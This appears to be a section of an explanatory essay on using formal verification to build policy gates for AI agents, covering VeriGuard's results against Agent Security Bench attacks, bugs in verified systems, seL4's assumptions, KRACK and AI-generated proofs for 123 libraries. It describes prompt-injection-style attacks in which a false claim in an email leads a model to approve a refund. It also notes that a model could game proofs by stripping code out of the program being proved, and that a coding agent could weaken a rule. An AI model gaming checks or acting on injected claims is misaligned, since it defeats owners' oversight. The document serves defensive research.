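1. A language model writes a policy as a Python function, along with constraints that the function must satisfy.
2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
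3. It generates tests and revises the function until they pass.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

The statement that Nagini proves has the form:

{precondition} policy function {postcondition}

Formal verification proves that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the postcondition is true when it ends. For the refund gate, the precondition might be that no amount is negative, and the postcondition might be that the function allows a refund above $200 only if its "approved" argument is true.

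In VeriGuard's experiments, however, a language model supplies the verified function's arguments while the agent is working, based on the record of what the agent is doing. Like an agent filling in a "manager approved" field, that model could fill in an argument based on a false claim in an email, and the function would then allow the refund, as the proof permits. An example in the system's own instructions includes an email request that names "Dona Jhonson" but gives no address for her, yet the sample answer contains the address dona@example.com. If the email tool then sent the message to a different address, the policy would have checked the wrong one.

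Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four models on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none did. A much simpler defence, which asked a language model whether an action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4, they completed 85.1% of tasks under VeriGuard and 68.3% under the simpler defence.

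It is hard to tell how much the proofs contributed to VeriGuard's results. The researchers added its components one at a time, and attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof could still matter for rare inputs that a benchmark doesn't include. In another variant, VeriGuard warned the agent about a violation and asked for a new plan but didn't block anything, and 11.9% of attacks succeeded. The policies had passed the same checks, but the agent could ignore the warnings.

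A formally verified policy can also refuse actions it should allow. On a test of web agents with access rules, VeriGuard with GPT-4.1 caught every forbidden action, but about one in eleven of its refusals was wrong. These errors could come from the constraints or from the model that fills in the arguments. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on users checking the generated constraints by hand.

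### Bugs in verified systems

The best evidence about what verification misses comes from looking for bugs in systems that already have proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

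| Where the bugs lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified part and the outside world | 11 | Text inside one request could run as a second command |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A repeated request could run twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports on more than eight months of searching for bugs in verified systems, including Verdi. The search found no bugs in the protocols, although protocol bugs are common even in mature unverified systems, so verification worked as intended. Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, where programmers had made wrong assumptions about networks, files and other software. For example, Verdi's programmers assumed that a single network read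 would return a whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one.

Three prototypes are too small a sample to give a bug rate for verified software in general, but the results suggest that the owner of a verified gate should test the unproved parts first. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests only those parts, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

*Keel* (2026), a newer paper, shows how well verification can work when the program is small and its input is well defined. It describes a verified checker for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The checker examines the proofs that come with small programs before the kernel accepts them, so it is a kind of gate. The proof of Keel itself assumes that the compiler and the machine's memory behave as specified, so its developers also tested it. They sent it about 64 million altered proofs, and it never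 crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same kind of testing found five bugs in another checker.

### The assumptions behind seL4

The seL4 kernel is the best-known piece of verified system software. Its proof shows that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what the specification requires, according to Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*. A gate could use such a kernel to keep an agent on the same machine from changing the gate's memory. The kernel's developers are unusually open about what the proof takes for granted. Their main assumptions are:

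- The processor and memory work as specified.
- The small amount of code in assembly language, which controls the processor directly, is correct.
- The start-up code loads the kernel properly.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write straight to memory are either switched off or trusted.

The original proof also assumed that the C compiler was correct. Later work removed that assumption for some processors by checking the compiled program. The assumption that the hardware works correctly can fail under attack. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring bits flip, which changes data the program has no permission to change.

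Even if every assumption holds, the kernel enforces whatever permissions the owner hands out, including any that let an agent change the gate.

### KRACK and the missing step

Assumptions are easier to check when they are on a list. In KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, the problem was a step missing from the model. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms that both sides are genuine. The attack works like this:

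1. After the third message, the phone installs the key and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
3. The router gets no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The phone installs the same key again and resets its packet counter.

The phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the counter. After the reset, it uses the same stream again. If x and y are two packets, k is the shared stream, and ⊕ combines bits so that applying the same stream twice cancels it out, then:

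(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y

An attacker who knows or can guess x can now work out y without learning the key. The phone and router are still genuine and the key is still secret, so the attack does not contradict the proof. The model did not cover when or how often a device installs the key. The shop's double refund is the same kind of failure, because the gate checks that an approval exists but not how often the agent uses it.

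### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest recent effort derives its specifications from existing tests instead of writing new ones. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem released proofs covering 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code. Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, short test programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Theorem's software turns each harness into a mathematical statement that it never crashes, and Claude writes the proof.

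*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that covered 239 harnesses, with a typical proof running to about 600,000 lines. Nobody needs to read those lines, because a separate program checks every step. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version. Because Claude could have made a proof easier by changing the program until there was little left to crash, the researchers penalised and audited patches. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

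The proofs have clear limits:

- They cover inputs smaller than 64 MB.
- They cover programs with a single thread, meaning one sequence of steps at a time.
- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use.
- They cover only the calls that the harness makes to the library.

The restriction to one type of processor may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete program for the x86 processors found in most servers.

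A more serious restriction is that the proof covers only the calls the harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading data in pieces. The library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the two lengths are equal, so one can prove that the harness never crashes. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. Attackers often use such errors to steal data from memory.

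As a remedy, Lim and colleagues wrote harnesses that try every permitted order of calls for each of 29 libraries. These harnesses are much harder to prove, and the researchers have released them as open challenges.

For a gate, a proof like Claude's would reduce the risk that a malformed request crashes the parser or lets an attacker take control of it, but it would not show that the gate and the application read requests the same way. A stronger specification could help. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. If a gate and an application both had such a proof for the same unambiguous standard, they would read every valid request the same way.

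### What remains hard when proofs are cheap

In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that with AI, proofs would take little effort to produce. He reasoned that a model's mistakes do little harm in this work, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). The proofs for the 123 libraries largely confirm his prediction. By comparison, the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years to verify.

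A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if it proves the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, give an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a model a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable because its condition is never true. Something similar would happen if the formal model of the refund gate allowed only amounts from 0 to 200. The solver would report that no refund above $200 goes out without approval, but only because the model contains no such refunds.

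Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote Lean versions of graduate-level statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. People make these mistakes too, but a person who spends months on a proof has many chances to notice that the statement is odd. When a model produces the statement and the proof in an afternoon, someone has to set aside time to read the statement.

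Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove things to what to prove. That seems right for the refund gate's policy, where the proof takes a moment and working out what the owner wants is the hard part. For a whole system, code that the proofs don't cover is also a problem. Only two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications, while 11 were in code outside the proofs. As proofs become easier to write, they should gradually cover more of that code, but the new proofs will need accurate descriptions of networks, payment systems and other things the gate's owner doesn't control. Succinct, a company that used Claude to verify a cryptographic paper, also reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the definitions everything else relied on was harder than writing the proofs. Reviewers found the work much easier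 with each English theorem next to its Lean version.

The shop can use that layout too, with a short list of requirements in English and the formula beside each one. A solver can also help the owner discover missing requirements. For example, the owner could have used it to compute the largest refund the gate would allow on a $30 order without approval. The result, $200, would have exposed the specification error in the original rules.

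The list of requirements is most useful when somebody changes the rules. Suppose it says that refunds go only to the card that paid, and the shop's software runs the solver before accepting any rule change. If an employee or a coding agent deletes the card condition to stop complaints about replacement cards, the solver finds a case where the changed rules would allow a refund to a stranger's card, and the software rejects the change. This protection fails if somebody weakens the requirement along with the rule, so a different person should have to approve changes to the list.

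A proof can help with each of the seven conditions in the gate's guarantee, though for some of them it covers very little:

| Condition | What a proof can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rules match the intent | The rules have every property on the owner's list | Wishes that nobody wrote down, or wrote down wrongly |
| The gate reads the request and the facts correctly | The parser follows a written standard | Applications that depart from the standard, and false or outdated facts |
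| Every effect passes through the gate | Programs on one machine have no other route, given their permissions | Forgotten passwords and outside services |
| The gate can decide the policy | Every decision finishes and depends only on information the gate has | Harms that the chosen policy doesn't describe |
| The rules still fit the world | Each new version of the rules keeps the listed properties | Changes in the business that make an assumption false |
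| The gate is running and blocking | The program doesn't crash on any input within stated limits | Power cuts, overloads, log-only mode and emergency overrides |
| Nobody unauthorised can change the gate | Other programs can't write to its memory, and it rejects unsigned rules | Stolen keys, hardware faults and misuse by people with access |
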